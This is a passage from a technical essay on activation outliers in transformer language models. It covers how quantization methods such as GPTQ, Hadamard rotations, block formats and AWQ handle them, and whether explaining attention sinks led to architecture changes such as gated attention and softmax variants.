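GPTQ rounds the weights for one input column at a time, and after each step it adjusts the weights it hasn't rounded yet to cancel as much of the error as it can. Quantizing OPT-175B took about four hours on one GPU. At 4 bits per weight, the model's perplexity rose from 8.34 to 8.37, compared with 10.54 for plain rounding. At 3 bits, it was 8.68, compared with more than 7,000 for plain rounding.

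GPTQ never locates outliers, but they still affect how it quantizes the weights. On its own, an error of $\delta_j$ in a weight for column $j$ adds $\delta_j^2 \sum_t X_{tj}^2$ to the quantity above. An error in a weight that multiplies activations of around 60 therefore adds about 3,600 times as much as the same error in a weight that multiplies activations of around 1. The activations on the sample text determine how much each weight's error matters, so the engineer doesn't need to find the outliers first.

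Like other weight-only methods, this one does not speed up the arithmetic. The GPU converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, so all the speedup comes from moving fewer bytes out of memory. That is enough when a model writes one token at a time for one user, where the 3-bit OPT-175B ran about 3.25 times as fast as the 16-bit version. With large batches or long prompts, the GPU uses each weight for many tokens, and Khaki and colleagues note that the speed of the multiplications then becomes increasingly important.

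Frantar and colleagues knew about the outliers and describe the finding of Dettmers and colleagues in their section on earlier work. They say they did not quantize activations because these weren't a significant bottleneck for their intended uses. LLM.int8() was meant to save memory, and GPTQ, which came out two months later, saved more. It fit OPT-175B on one 80-gigabyte GPU, while LLM.int8() needed three. Someone who only wants a model to fit on fewer chips hardly needs to analyze activation outliers.

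### Rotating before rounding

Anyone who also wants fast low-bit arithmetic has to round the activations. A rotation makes that easier without the engineer having to find the large columns. Take an orthogonal matrix $Q$, meaning one for which $QQ^T$ is the identity. Multiply the activations by $Q$ and the weights by its transpose, and the two cancel:

$$XW = X\,(QQ^{T})\,W = (XQ)(Q^{T}W)$$

The product is the same as before, but the quantizer now sees $XQ$ instead of $X$. The usual choice for $Q$ is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. Engineers build large ones from small ones:

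$$H_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad H_{2d} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{bmatrix} H_d & H_d \\ H_d & -H_d \end{bmatrix}$$

Suppose a row of 4,096 activations contains a single 64 and zeros elsewhere. After the rotation, every coordinate is

$$\pm\frac{64}{\sqrt{4096}} = \pm 1$$

The row's length hasn't changed, since $64^2 = 4096 \times 1^2$, but no coordinate stands out any more. If the other 4,095 values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a 4-bit quantizer needs a step of 64/7, or about 9, before the rotation, and it rounds practically all the ordinary values to zero. After the rotation, the largest value is probably between 4 and 5, so the step is about 0.65.

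A rotation has the same effect whichever column the outlier is in. The outlier could even move to a different column for every token, which would make SmoothQuant's precomputed factors useless. So a rotation doesn't depend on the discovery that outliers stay in fixed columns. It only requires that a few of the values in each row be much larger than the rest, up to a limit.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the whole residual stream this way without adding any computation when the model runs. The engineer first moves RMSNorm's learned scale into the next weights, so that RMSNorm only divides each row by its length. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so rotating before or after normalizing gives the same result. Every block's input weights absorb $Q^T$ and its output weights absorb $Q$. Inside a block, nonlinear functions prevent the weights from absorbing some rotations,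 so the model has to perform these as it runs. With a Hadamard matrix, rotating a row of 4,096 numbers takes about 49,000 additions and subtractions, compared with nearly 17 million multiplications for an arbitrary matrix.

The table gives perplexities for Llama 2 with weights and activations at 4 bits. QUIK is an earlier method that finds outlier columns from sample text and keeps them at higher precision.

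| Method | Columns at higher precision | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model | all | 5.47 | 4.88 | 3.32 |
| SmoothQuant | 0 | 83.12 | 35.88 | not given |
| QUIK | 256 | 8.87 | 7.78 | 6.91 |
| QuaRot | 0 | 6.10 | 5.40 | 3.79 |

QuaRot's 4-bit results depend on sample text because they use GPTQ for the weights. At 8 bits, Ashkboos and colleagues needed no sample text, so an engineer could have produced those models without measuring any activations. Plain rounding after the rotation gave perplexities of 5.50 for the 7B model and 3.33 for the 70B model.

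### Where the rotation idea came from

Rotation entered language-model quantization through a theory about weights. Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *QuIP*, wanted to know when careful rounding provably beats plain rounding. The answer depends on a property called incoherence, which they adapted from work on reconstructing incomplete matrices. An $m \times n$ weight matrix is $\mu$-incoherent if no entry is more than $\mu$ times the root-mean-square entry:

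$$|W_{ij}| \le \mu\,\frac{\lVert W\rVert_F}{\sqrt{mn}}$$

QuIP multiplies the weight matrices by random orthogonal matrices. With high probability, this makes the weights similar in magnitude and keeps the directions in which rounding errors do most harm from lining up with single columns. At 2 bits per weight, Llama 2 70B had a perplexity of 6.33 with QuIP and 123.9 with GPTQ, compared with 3.32 at 16 bits.

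Chee and colleagues call incoherence "a principled form of outlier reduction" and cite LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant, so they knew about outliers in activations, but their argument doesn't depend on those outliers. The harmful directions come from a layer's inputs, and an outlier column is an extreme case of such a direction lining up with a column. The theory covers that case whether or not anyone has observed it. The main text of their paper cites no interpretability research.

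QuIP left the activations in 16 bits and had to undo its rotations as the model ran, which made generation about 1.5 times slower than with GPTQ. SliceGPT, a 2024 pruning method, showed that a transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's output, and QuaRot uses this result to avoid most of the slowdown. Unlike QuIP, QuaRot was a direct response to outliers. Ashkboos and colleagues open the QuaRot paper with the problem of large activations and credit LLM.int8(), SmoothQuant and *Outlier Suppression* for it. All three are engineering papers, and their reference list contains no interpretability research.

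The exception is *SpinQuant* (2024), by Liu, Zhao and colleagues at Meta. They name two inspirations for using rotations, SliceGPT and a 2023 study in which three Anthropic researchers rotated the residual stream to understand it. They cite the Anthropic study again for the intuition that a random rotation blends large and small values. One team member, Tijmen Blankevoort, had co-written the 2021 Qualcomm study of BERT.

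This is a direct and acknowledged influence from interpretability research, but it probably didn't change much. QuaRot, which appeared slightly earlier, rotates the residual stream in the same way and doesn't cite the Anthropic study. *DFRot* (2024), a later rotation method, traces the idea from QuIP to its successor QuIP#, which introduced Hadamard matrices, and then to QuaRot and SpinQuant. It names no interpretability work in that history. Without the Anthropic study, engineers would very likely have built rotated models at about the same time.

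SpinQuant learns the rotation instead of choosing it at random. Liu and colleagues tried 100 random rotations on Llama 2 7B with 4-bit weights and activations, and the best beat the worst by 13 points of average accuracy. Random Hadamard matrices did better overall, but their accuracy still varied by up to 6 points. They therefore adjusted the rotation on 800 text samples to minimize the quantized model's loss, keeping the weights fixed. With weights, activations and stored attention keys and values all at 4 bits, the model averaged 64.0 percent on eight reasoning tests, compared with 66.9 before quantization. SmoothQuant scored 39.0. LLM-QAT, which applies quantization-aware training to large models, scored 44.9, so retraining doesn't reliably preserve accuracy at 4 bits either.

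Liu and colleagues describe the Hadamard matrix as a sensible choice when the network is a black box, and suggest that someone who knows the activations can do better. Comparing QuaRot with SpinQuant gives a rough estimate of how much better. On Llama 3 8B at the same 4-bit setting, QuaRot scored 63.3 percent and SpinQuant 65.5, compared with 69.6 for the original model. By learning from sample data, SpinQuant closed about a third of the gap QuaRot left, though even SpinQuant didn't need a list of the outlier columns.

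### When rotation makes things worse

Rotation can fail on massive activations, the extreme single values that appear on only a few tokens. Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025), in *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*, measured rounding errors layer by layer in Llama 2 7B at 4 bits. Rotation usually reduced the error more than smoothing did. But rotation produced a larger error than using neither method in two layers where the input to the last matrix of the feed-forward block contained values above 1,000.

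If a row contains outliers $o_i$ among $d$ values, and $\epsilon$ stands for the ordinary ones, the largest value after a Hadamard rotation is about

$$\max|\hat{t}| = \frac{\sum_i |o_i|}{\sqrt{d}} + |\epsilon|$$

These layers have 11,008 input columns, so the rotation spreads a single value of 1,000 into shares of about 9.5 in every coordinate, and rounding introduces an error into each share. Without the rotation, rounding would store the huge value almost exactly but lose the small values in that row.

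Czakó and colleagues fix this by smoothing before they rotate. At a migration strength of 0.5, the outlier's contribution falls from $|o|/\sqrt{d}$ to $\sqrt{|o|\,w/d}$, where $w$ is the largest weight that multiplies the outlier. For an outlier of 1,000 and a weight of 1, the contribution is 0.3 instead of 9.5. But smoothing requires knowing the size of each column, which rotation was supposed to make unnecessary.

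The failure may matter little in practice. Czakó and colleagues tested one model on 128 tokens and didn't measure perplexity. QuaRot rotates the inputs to the same kind of layer in the same model, yet the model's perplexity at 4 bits is only 0.63 higher than the original's.

### A separate scale for every small block

Block number formats give each small block of values its own scale, which confines an outlier's damage to its block. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 values and NVFP4 uses blocks of 16. In a row of 4,096 activations with six outlier columns, blocks of 16 leave at most 90 ordinary values, or about 2 percent, sharing a scale with an outlier. Those values still lose as much precision as they would with one scale for the whole row. The largest 4-bit number in these formats is 6 and the smallest above zero is 0.5, so an outlier of 64 sets the scale at 64/6, or about 10.7, and any value in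 its block smaller than about 2.7 in magnitude rounds to zero.

Sharing one exponent across a block of numbers doesn't require knowing about outliers. Microsoft engineers described such a format in 2020, before anyone had diagnosed the outlier problem in 8-bit BERT. Bondarenko and colleagues cited it the following year as one of several alternative schemes.

However, outlier handling is still useful with small blocks. NVIDIA's 2025 recipe for pretraining in NVFP4 applies random Hadamard rotations to some tensors to limit outliers within blocks. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared several methods, including MXFP4, on models that reason step by step. They found that quantizing weights and activations to 8 bits was nearly lossless, but that lower precision was risky. For quantizing both weights and activations, they recommend FlatQuant, which applies a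 learned transformation to the activations before rounding them.

The best recent evidence on how much outlier handling is still needed comes from the 4-bit tests that Khaki and colleagues published in November 2026. One of their comparison methods, AWQ, works like SmoothQuant: it moves scaling factors between activations and weights according to the size of the activations. The table gives perplexities for weights quantized to 4 bits in blocks.

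| Model and method | 16-bit activations | 4-bit activations |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, plain rounding | 6.05 | 6.85 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, AWQ | 5.48 | 5.62 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, plain rounding | 8.43 | 8.67 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, AWQ | 8.34 | 8.57 |

In Nemotron, rounding the activations as well as the weights raised perplexity by 0.80 with plain rounding but by only 0.14 with AWQ. In Qwen3.5-4B, the increase was about the same with plain rounding (0.24) and AWQ (0.23). The runs with 4-bit activations used smaller blocks for the weights, so the true increase from rounding activations is probably somewhat larger in every row. The two models may differ because Qwen3.5-4B has small outliers, like those Chen, Tian and colleagues measured in some other Qwen3.5 models.

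Perplexity also doesn't reflect all of the damage. On AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-4B fell from 87.8 percent to 58.9 with plain 4-bit rounding, and AWQ brought it back to 80.0. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, AWQ scored 69.9, below plain rounding's 72.6. Column sizes are still worth measuring for some models and tasks, but an engineer can't assume that using them will help.

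### Did the inventors already know about outliers?

Engineers had quantization-aware training and block formats before anyone connected outliers to quantization, so neither depended on the discovery of outliers. GPTQ and QuIP were developed with knowledge of outliers, but GPTQ leaves activations unquantized for another reason, and QuIP derives its method from a theory of rounding.

QuaRot's rotation works without any information about where the outliers are. Ashkboos and colleagues chose it, however, because they knew from engineers who had studied failing models that outliers made activations difficult to round. Their choice relied on knowing that outliers exist, but not on knowing which columns contain them or why.

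They might have reached the same method without it. QuIP already rotated weights, and its obvious weakness was the time it spent undoing the rotations. Ashkboos had co-written SliceGPT, which showed how to avoid most of that work by leaving the residual stream rotated. Combining the two to speed up QuIP would also have rotated the activations, and anyone who then tried rounding them would have found that it worked.

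## Did explaining the outliers lead to better model designs?

Explaining the outliers led directly to a better design at least once. In 2023, the Qualcomm engineers who had traced BERT's 8-bit failures to a few columns worked out why training might produce such large values, and used the explanation to build models that need no correction before quantization. The evidence is weaker for the models in wide use today. Alibaba's Qwen models now contain a similar design, but its developers arrived at it by comparing more than 30 variants and studied the outliers afterwards.

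### Why doing nothing takes large numbers

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) first checked which tokens had outliers. They ran the MNLI validation set through BERT-base and recorded the outliers in the feed-forward output of layers 10 and 11, using the threshold they had set in 2021. Over 97 percent of these outliers were on separators, full stops and commas.

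They then examined an attention head that gave almost all its attention to those same tokens. The tokens had value vectors close to zero, so the head's output was also close to zero and barely changed each token's representation. They picked this head because column 180, which had the most outliers, falls in the third block of 64 columns, which they matched to the third head. That reasoning is doubtful, since every head's queries, keys and values draw on all 768 columns, but they found similar patterns in other heads. An image-recognition transformer behaved similarly, with background patches in place of punctuation.

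Bondarenko and colleagues again credit the no-op idea to Clark's group, and also to another 2019 paper, *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, by Kovaleva, Romanov, Rogers and Rumshisky. Three of those four later co-wrote *BERT Busters*. The Qualcomm team expanded their 2021 hypothesis into a chain of causes that leads from the no-op to the outliers:

1. For some tokens, a head does best to output almost nothing. Its attention weights must still sum to one, so it puts nearly all of them on uninformative tokens whose value vectors can shrink during training.
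2. The weights on all other tokens must then be close to zero, which requires a large gap between the scores going into the softmax.
3. LayerNorm rescales whatever the previous feed-forward block wrote, so that block has to write a very large number for the gap to survive.
4. Softmax never reaches exactly zero, so training always has a slight reason to make the number larger.

The second and fourth steps follow from the formula for softmax, which gives a token zero weight only if another token's score is infinitely higher:

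$$\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = 0 \;\Leftrightarrow\; \exists\, j \neq i:\; x_j - x_i = +\infty$$

The gap doesn't have to be enormous. In a sequence of 128 tokens, a head that puts 99 percent of its attention on one token needs a gap of about 9.4 if the other 127 have equal scores. Putting 99.9 percent on that token takes a gap of about 11.8. Most of the growth must therefore come from the third step.

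In a row of 768 numbers, one column might hold an outlier while the rest have a typical size of 1. Before the learned scale, LayerNorm turns an outlier of 10 into about 9.4, one of 100 into 26.7, and one of 700 into 27.7, which is practically the maximum possible. Going from 100 to 700 barely raises the outlier's normalized value, but it shrinks the other columns from about 0.27 to 0.04, so the row looks almost the same whichever token it belongs to.

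Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, prove a conditional version of the first step. Suppose the uninformative token's value vector has length at most $c_0$, while every other value vector extends at least $c_1$ in some shared direction. To keep its output no longer than $\delta$, the head must give the uninformative token a weight $p$ of at least

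$$p \ge \frac{c_1 - \delta}{c_0 + c_1}$$

With $c_0 = 0.1$, $c_1 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that is 82 percent. The proof depends on the ordinary tokens' values sharing a direction. If they pointed in different directions, they could cancel, and the head could output almost nothing while attending to all of the ordinary tokens.

### Letting a head output zero

If heads grow outliers because they can't reach zero, a designer can give them another way to get there. The Qualcomm team's first design, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off whatever falls outside it:

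$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\; \gamma \le 0$$

With $\gamma = -0.03$ and $\zeta = 1$, every weight below about 2.9 percent becomes exactly zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each one 0.8 percent, so all its weights become zero and it outputs zero without needing large scores. Clipped weights also pass back no gradient, which removes the pressure described in the fourth step.

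Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base from scratch twice with each of several settings. The table gives average perplexities and the largest activation in the attention layers' output.

| Setting | Perplexity, 16-bit | Largest activation | Perplexity, W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 4.49 | 735 | 1294 |
| Exact ones possible ($\zeta = 1.03$) | 4.49 | 741 | 1469 |
| Exact zeros, slight clipping ($\gamma = -0.003$) | 4.46 | 688 | 636 |
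| Exact zeros, stronger clipping ($\gamma = -0.03$) | 4.41 | 20 | 4.55 |
| Both zeros and ones ($\gamma = -0.03$, $\zeta = 1.03$) | 4.43 | 22 | 4.56 |

Stronger clipping at zero reduced the largest activation from 735 to 20, and the 8-bit model became almost as good as the 16-bit one. Clipping at one did not help. This difference follows from the explanation, but someone who only wanted smaller activations would have had no reason to expect it. The experiment therefore tests the explanation as well as demonstrating the method.

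The second design, gated attention, leaves the softmax alone and multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(G(x)) \odot \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q(x)K(x)^T}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)V(x)$$

The gate $G$ is a small learned function that computes one number per head for each token. A head can output almost nothing by closing its gate, wherever it attends. In BERT-base, the gates add less than 0.009 percent to the number of parameters. In smaller test runs, gates that began almost fully open left the outliers in place, and gates that began almost closed made the model worse.

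Gated attention gave BERT an 8-bit perplexity of 4.65. On the image model, plain 8-bit rounding lowered accuracy from 80.75 to 69.24 percent, while both new designs kept it at about 79.8 percent. Results were more mixed for OPT, which generates text and is therefore closer to current language models.

| Model | Attention | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | ordinary | 15.84 | 21.18 |
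| OPT-125M | clipped softmax | 16.29 | 37.20 |
| OPT-125M | gated | 15.55 | 16.02 |
| OPT-350M | ordinary | 13.19 | 37.52 |
| OPT-350M | gated | 13.01 | 14.42 |
| OPT-1.3B | ordinary | 12.13 | 989.6 |
| OPT-1.3B | gated | 12.21 | 29.95 |

Clipped softmax made the quantized OPT worse, and the Qualcomm team had no explanation. One possible reason is that tokens in OPT can only attend to earlier tokens. Near the start of a text, there are so few earlier tokens that attention spread evenly over them stays above the clipping threshold and isn't set to zero.

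The gate worked well in the two smaller models. At 1.3 billion parameters it prevented a collapse, but rounding still more than doubled the perplexity. Either the gate doesn't fully remove the training pressure that produces outliers, or something else causes some of them. Bondarenko and colleagues expected their designs to work in much larger models but tested none above 1.3 billion parameters.

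### A softmax that can add up to less than one

In 2023 Evan Miller proposed a smaller change in an essay called *Attention Is Off by One*. It adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_1(z)_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{1+\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator is equivalent to adding an imaginary token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zeros. If all 128 tokens in a sequence have a score of −10, ordinary softmax still gives them a total weight of 1. With the extra 1, their total weight is about 0.006, so the head's output is close to zero.

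The name "attention sink" comes from the StreamingLLM paper of September 2023 and describes an attention pattern related to the outliers. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, credits that paper with first formally identifying the effect in text-generating language models, where the sink is usually the first token. StreamingLLM was an engineering project about running models on very long inputs, and its main lesson was to keep the sink tokens' keys and values in memory. Three of its five authors had already dealt with outliers, Guangxuan Xiao and Song Han in SmoothQuant and Mike Lewis in LLM.int8().

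According to the survey, systematic attempts to remove sinks began in 2025, after a period of research into their causes. *Quantizable Transformers* doesn't fit that order, because it presented both an explanation and two designs in June 2023, three months before StreamingLLM.

In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues connected attention sinks to massive activations in large language models. As Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations in the layers after those activations first appear. Sun, Chen and colleagues interpreted the activations as fixed biases that the model needs but that carry no information about the text. The Qualcomm team had already made the connection in BERT, and this interpretability research extended it to much larger models.

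OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, have learned sinks, meaning that each head learns the size of the extra term that Miller fixed at 1. Chen, Lee and colleagues list gpt-oss among the models that don't need their quantization method because the design already suppresses massive activations. Since the extra term has no obvious purpose except to let a head ignore every token, the no-op explanation very probably influenced this design, directly or indirectly.

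Other replacements for softmax have had similar effects in smaller models. *Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) used a rectified softmax whose weights don't have to sum to one. In a 340-million-parameter model, it reduced the kurtosis of the hidden states, a measure of how extreme the rarest values are, from 33,510 to 340. The largest and smallest activations also shrank by about a factor of ten.

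### Where Qwen's gate came from

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked on Alibaba's Qwen team, tested the gate at a much larger scale in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They trained more than 30 variants of a 15-billion-parameter model that uses about 2.5 billion parameters per token, and also tested gates in 1.7-billion-parameter models. Some training runs used 3.5 trillion tokens.

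The Qwen team started by asking how much gates improve performance. Gates are a very old idea in neural networks, but many recent designs included them alongside other changes, so nobody could tell how much the gates contributed. One such design, Switch Heads, uses a gate to choose between several "experts" inside the attention block. When the team reduced it to a single expert, leaving nothing to choose, most of the benefit remained, which suggested that the gate itself was useful.

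They then tried gates in five positions: after the queries, the keys, the values, the attention-weighted average, and the block's final output. They also varied whether heads shared a gate, whether the gate multiplied or added, and which function it used. A gate right after the weighted average worked best, lowering perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Using the same number of extra parameters for more attention heads lowered it only to 5.953.

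The paper first explains the improvement without mentioning sinks. A head's value and output projections are both linear, so together they form a single linear map of limited rank, and a gate between them adds a nonlinearity. The researchers then noticed that the best gates were mostly closed, with an average score of 0.116. They hypothesized that gating might therefore reduce attention sinks, and measured sinks and activations to check.

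| Gate | Perplexity | Attention on first token | Mean largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1053 |
| After the average, one per number | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| After the average, one per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| After the average, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| After the values | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| After the average, same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
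| After the average, can't close below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

By the paper's own account, the researchers arrived at the gate by comparing many variants in search of better performance, not by deriving it from the sink explanation. They analysed the disappearance of the sinks later. The breadth of the search supports this account, although papers often tidy up the order of events. Someone working from the no-op argument would have had little reason to put gates on queries and keys.

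They cite *Quantizable Transformers* as the work most closely related to theirs and say that it used gating mainly to remove outliers for quantization. Their version with one gate per head is almost the same as that 2023 design. The main difference is that each gate reads the token's whole hidden state, while the 2023 gate reads only the part assigned to its head. This version came within 0.03 of the best perplexity in the comparison, so a broad search led to a design very close to the one the explanation had suggested two years earlier.

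The results also support the explanation. Gates that can't close, or that stay the same for every input, leave most of the sink in place. In the gated model, the average size of the attention output fell from 0.71 before the gate to 0.05 after it, close to the level in the ungated model. Qiu and colleagues infer that the gate may do the same job as the sink.

Qiu and colleagues did not test quantization. They recommend the gate because it improves performance, makes training more stable and helps with long inputs, while reducing speed by less than 2 percent. In one comparison on a trillion tokens, the ordinary model failed to train at a high learning rate, while the gated model trained well. Smaller activations may account for part of this, but probably not all, because training at the high learning rate still failed when the team instead capped what each block could add to the residual stream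 at 300 or 100.

Qwen3.5, a later model family from Alibaba, has gates on its softmax attention layers. Of the 24 models that Chen, Tian and colleagues measured, a small version, Qwen3.5-0.8B, had the lowest peak. The gate probably contributed to that, but three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5 don't use softmax attention, so the measurement can't show how much. Qwen3.5's developers had other reasons to adopt this design, but it also benefits people who quantize the model.

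### Sinks without outliers, and outliers without sinks

In the Qwen table, gating the values removed most of the massive activations but left about 30 percent of attention on the first token. This fits poorly with the 2023 argument that large activations are how a head concentrates its attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the connection by training versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one thing at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

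| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Squashing function instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| One gate per head, depending on the hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate per head, same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

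The second and third rows show that changing the normalization alone can remove most of a model's massive activations without removing its sinks or making it worse at predicting text. The squashing function acts on each number separately, so one huge value can't shrink the token's other values, and producing one has no benefit. This fits the third step of the Qualcomm argument, that outliers grow because they have to get through normalization. The model still uses the first token as a sink by some other means, so outliers are only one way to make a sink.

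The two gated rows agree with the Qwen results. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that a sink is a makeshift gate, and that the model stops using it once it has a real gate that responds to the input.

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the 2023 argument. When the training loss ignored the first 1,024 positions, sinks became much rarer, but the largest activation grew tenfold. If outliers exist to make sinks, the outliers should have shrunk. The few remaining sink heads might need larger values, though nothing in the experiment explains why they would.

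The Qualcomm argument suggested changing the softmax, but these results show that changing the normalization can also make activations much smaller. An engineer who only cares about quantization could therefore leave the sinks in place.

### Massive activations as a fixed vector

The same group also worked out how the first token gets its massive activation. Because it can attend only to itself, an attention block applies the same linear map to it whatever the rest of the text contains. This steers its vector towards a direction $s$ to which an early feed-forward block is extremely sensitive. For a normalized vector $h$, the block's output in an affected column $k$ is roughly

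$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^{T}h)^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ is very large. The affected columns share nearly the same $s$, so they all spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. In the seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked, over 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

Normalization then turns such a token into nearly the same vector every time, as in the worked example with an outlier of 700. Chen, Lee and colleagues found that in LLaMA-2-7B, the normalized sink token varied across texts about one ten-thousandth as much as ordinary tokens did. They describe the massive activation as an intermediate step in producing a fixed bias vector. The key and query weights make other tokens attend to this vector, and the value weights reduce it to almost nothing, which completes the no-op.

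If the vector is always the same, the model doesn't need to compute it. InsertQuant sets the sink token's activations to zero before the huge value can form, then inserts stored key and value vectors in the later layers. At 16 bits, this raised LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity only from 5.47 to 5.48. InsertQuant repairs trained models rather than introducing a new architecture, but it relies more on an explanation of the outliers than any of the repairs from 2021 to 2023 did.

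The test used 4-bit weights and activations and a single fixed scale for each activation tensor, a setting in which massive activations do the most harm. Plain rounding gave LLaMA-2-7B a perplexity of about 5,860, and adding QuaRot's rotation reduced it to 425. InsertQuant reduced it to 6.31. But PrefixQuant reached 6.21 using the rule of thumb that putting the usual sink tokens at the start of the input prevents new massive activations from forming later.

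The deeper explanation did not improve on the simpler observation for language models, but it helped with image models, which have no fixed vocabulary to choose a prefix from. For DINOv2 ViT-B, an image model from Meta, plain 8-bit rounding cut accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images from 84.7 to 6.0 percent, while InsertQuant kept it at 74.1 percent.

### A second softmax

Attention residuals, a recent change to the transformer, offer another test of the explanation. They replace the running sum of the residual stream with a weighted average of the earlier outputs, and a second softmax sets the weights:

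$$h_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \alpha_{i\to\ell}\, s_i, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1}\alpha_{i\to\ell} = 1$$

Here $s_i$ is the output of an earlier layer $i$, or the initial state for $i = 0$. If a sum-to-one rule produces outliers, a second such rule should make them worse. Luo, Dai and colleagues report this effect after adding attention residuals to LLaMA-3.2-1B and continuing its training. The largest activation rose from below 5 to as much as 28, and kurtosis rose from about 3 to between 50 and 70 in most layers.

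Their remedy, OASIS, uses Miller's version of softmax in both places and gives less weight to layers whose heads are mostly switched off. Averaged over three models, it lowered both the largest activation and W8A8 perplexity by 82 percent. Those reductions are relative to the models with attention residuals, so much of the improvement may only undo damage that the new design caused. The baseline's largest activation, below 5, is also far lower than the 122 that Chen, Tian and colleagues found in the mildest of their 24 models, so the two groups probably measured different parts of the network.

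A small pilot study, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), found the opposite effect. Attention residuals reduced the mean largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9, but the share of attention going to sinks rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.202. Part of the drop in activations is arithmetic, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, whereas a running sum can keep growing. The pilot used a block version of the method in a mixed architecture, while the OASIS team modified finished models, and either difference could explain the disagreement. For now, attention residuals don't provide clear evidence for or against the softmax explanation.

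### Outliers in models without softmax attention

Mamba is a recurrent language model that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of using softmax attention, so it doesn't need a sink. Each layer also includes a gate. If softmax were the only cause of outliers, Mamba wouldn't have any.

Mamba does have some activation outliers. Pierro and Abreu (2024), in *Mamba-PTQ*, looked for channels whose largest activation was more than six standard deviations from the layer's average. They found such channels at the inputs to Mamba's three largest linear layers, where they made up fewer than 1 percent of the total. Setting these channels to zero lowered average accuracy by 12.6 percent in a model with 130 million parameters and by 17.5 percent in one with 2.8 billion. The main text doesn't compare this with zeroing randomly chosen channels, so some of the drop might come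 from removing any channels at all.

The outliers also appear to make quantization harder. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Mamba-1.4B scored 64.95 percent before quantization and 63.01 percent with 8-bit weights. Rounding the activations to 8 bits as well lowered the score to 55.35 percent. This loss is substantial but much smaller than the collapse that plain rounding caused in OPT-1.3B.

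These results rule out softmax as the sole cause of outlier channels. They are weaker evidence about the extreme values in transformers, because a channel can pass a six-standard-deviation test without containing a value nearly as large as a massive activation. Pierro and Abreu also recorded only each channel's maximum, which doesn't show whether the channel is large for every token or just a few.

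Hybrid models allow a more direct comparison because they mix softmax attention with recurrent layers in one network. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied five kinds of recurrent layer in models with one softmax layer in every twelve. In at least 99.4 percent of cases, the sink token's largest activation within each run of recurrent layers came immediately before the next softmax layer. They also trained models with a single softmax layer at an early, middle or late position, and the spike moved with that layer. This is strong evidence that softmax attention causes massive activations, because the rest of the network stayed the same.

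Adding gates to the softmax layers made the spikes much smaller, but a weak one remained throughout training. Removing the gates from the recurrent layers, which far outnumbered the softmax layers, enlarged the spikes only moderately. The pattern also persists in the Qwen3.5 models, despite their built-in gates. The ungated hybrids depended on the spikes. Deleting just the four largest values on the first token before each softmax layer lowered their average accuracy over ten tasks from 51.6 to 29.4 percent.

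The no-op explanation therefore fits massive activations much better than outlier dimensions. The Qualcomm team developed it from values on separators and punctuation, whereas the columns that Dettmers and colleagues found in larger models were large for about three quarters of all tokens. It's not obvious why giving heads somewhere to put spare attention would require a column that is large for so many tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that training choices such as the optimizer also affect outliers. Those choices might explain some of the outliers that the no-op explanation doesn't.

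## What did interpretability researchers add after the quantization work?

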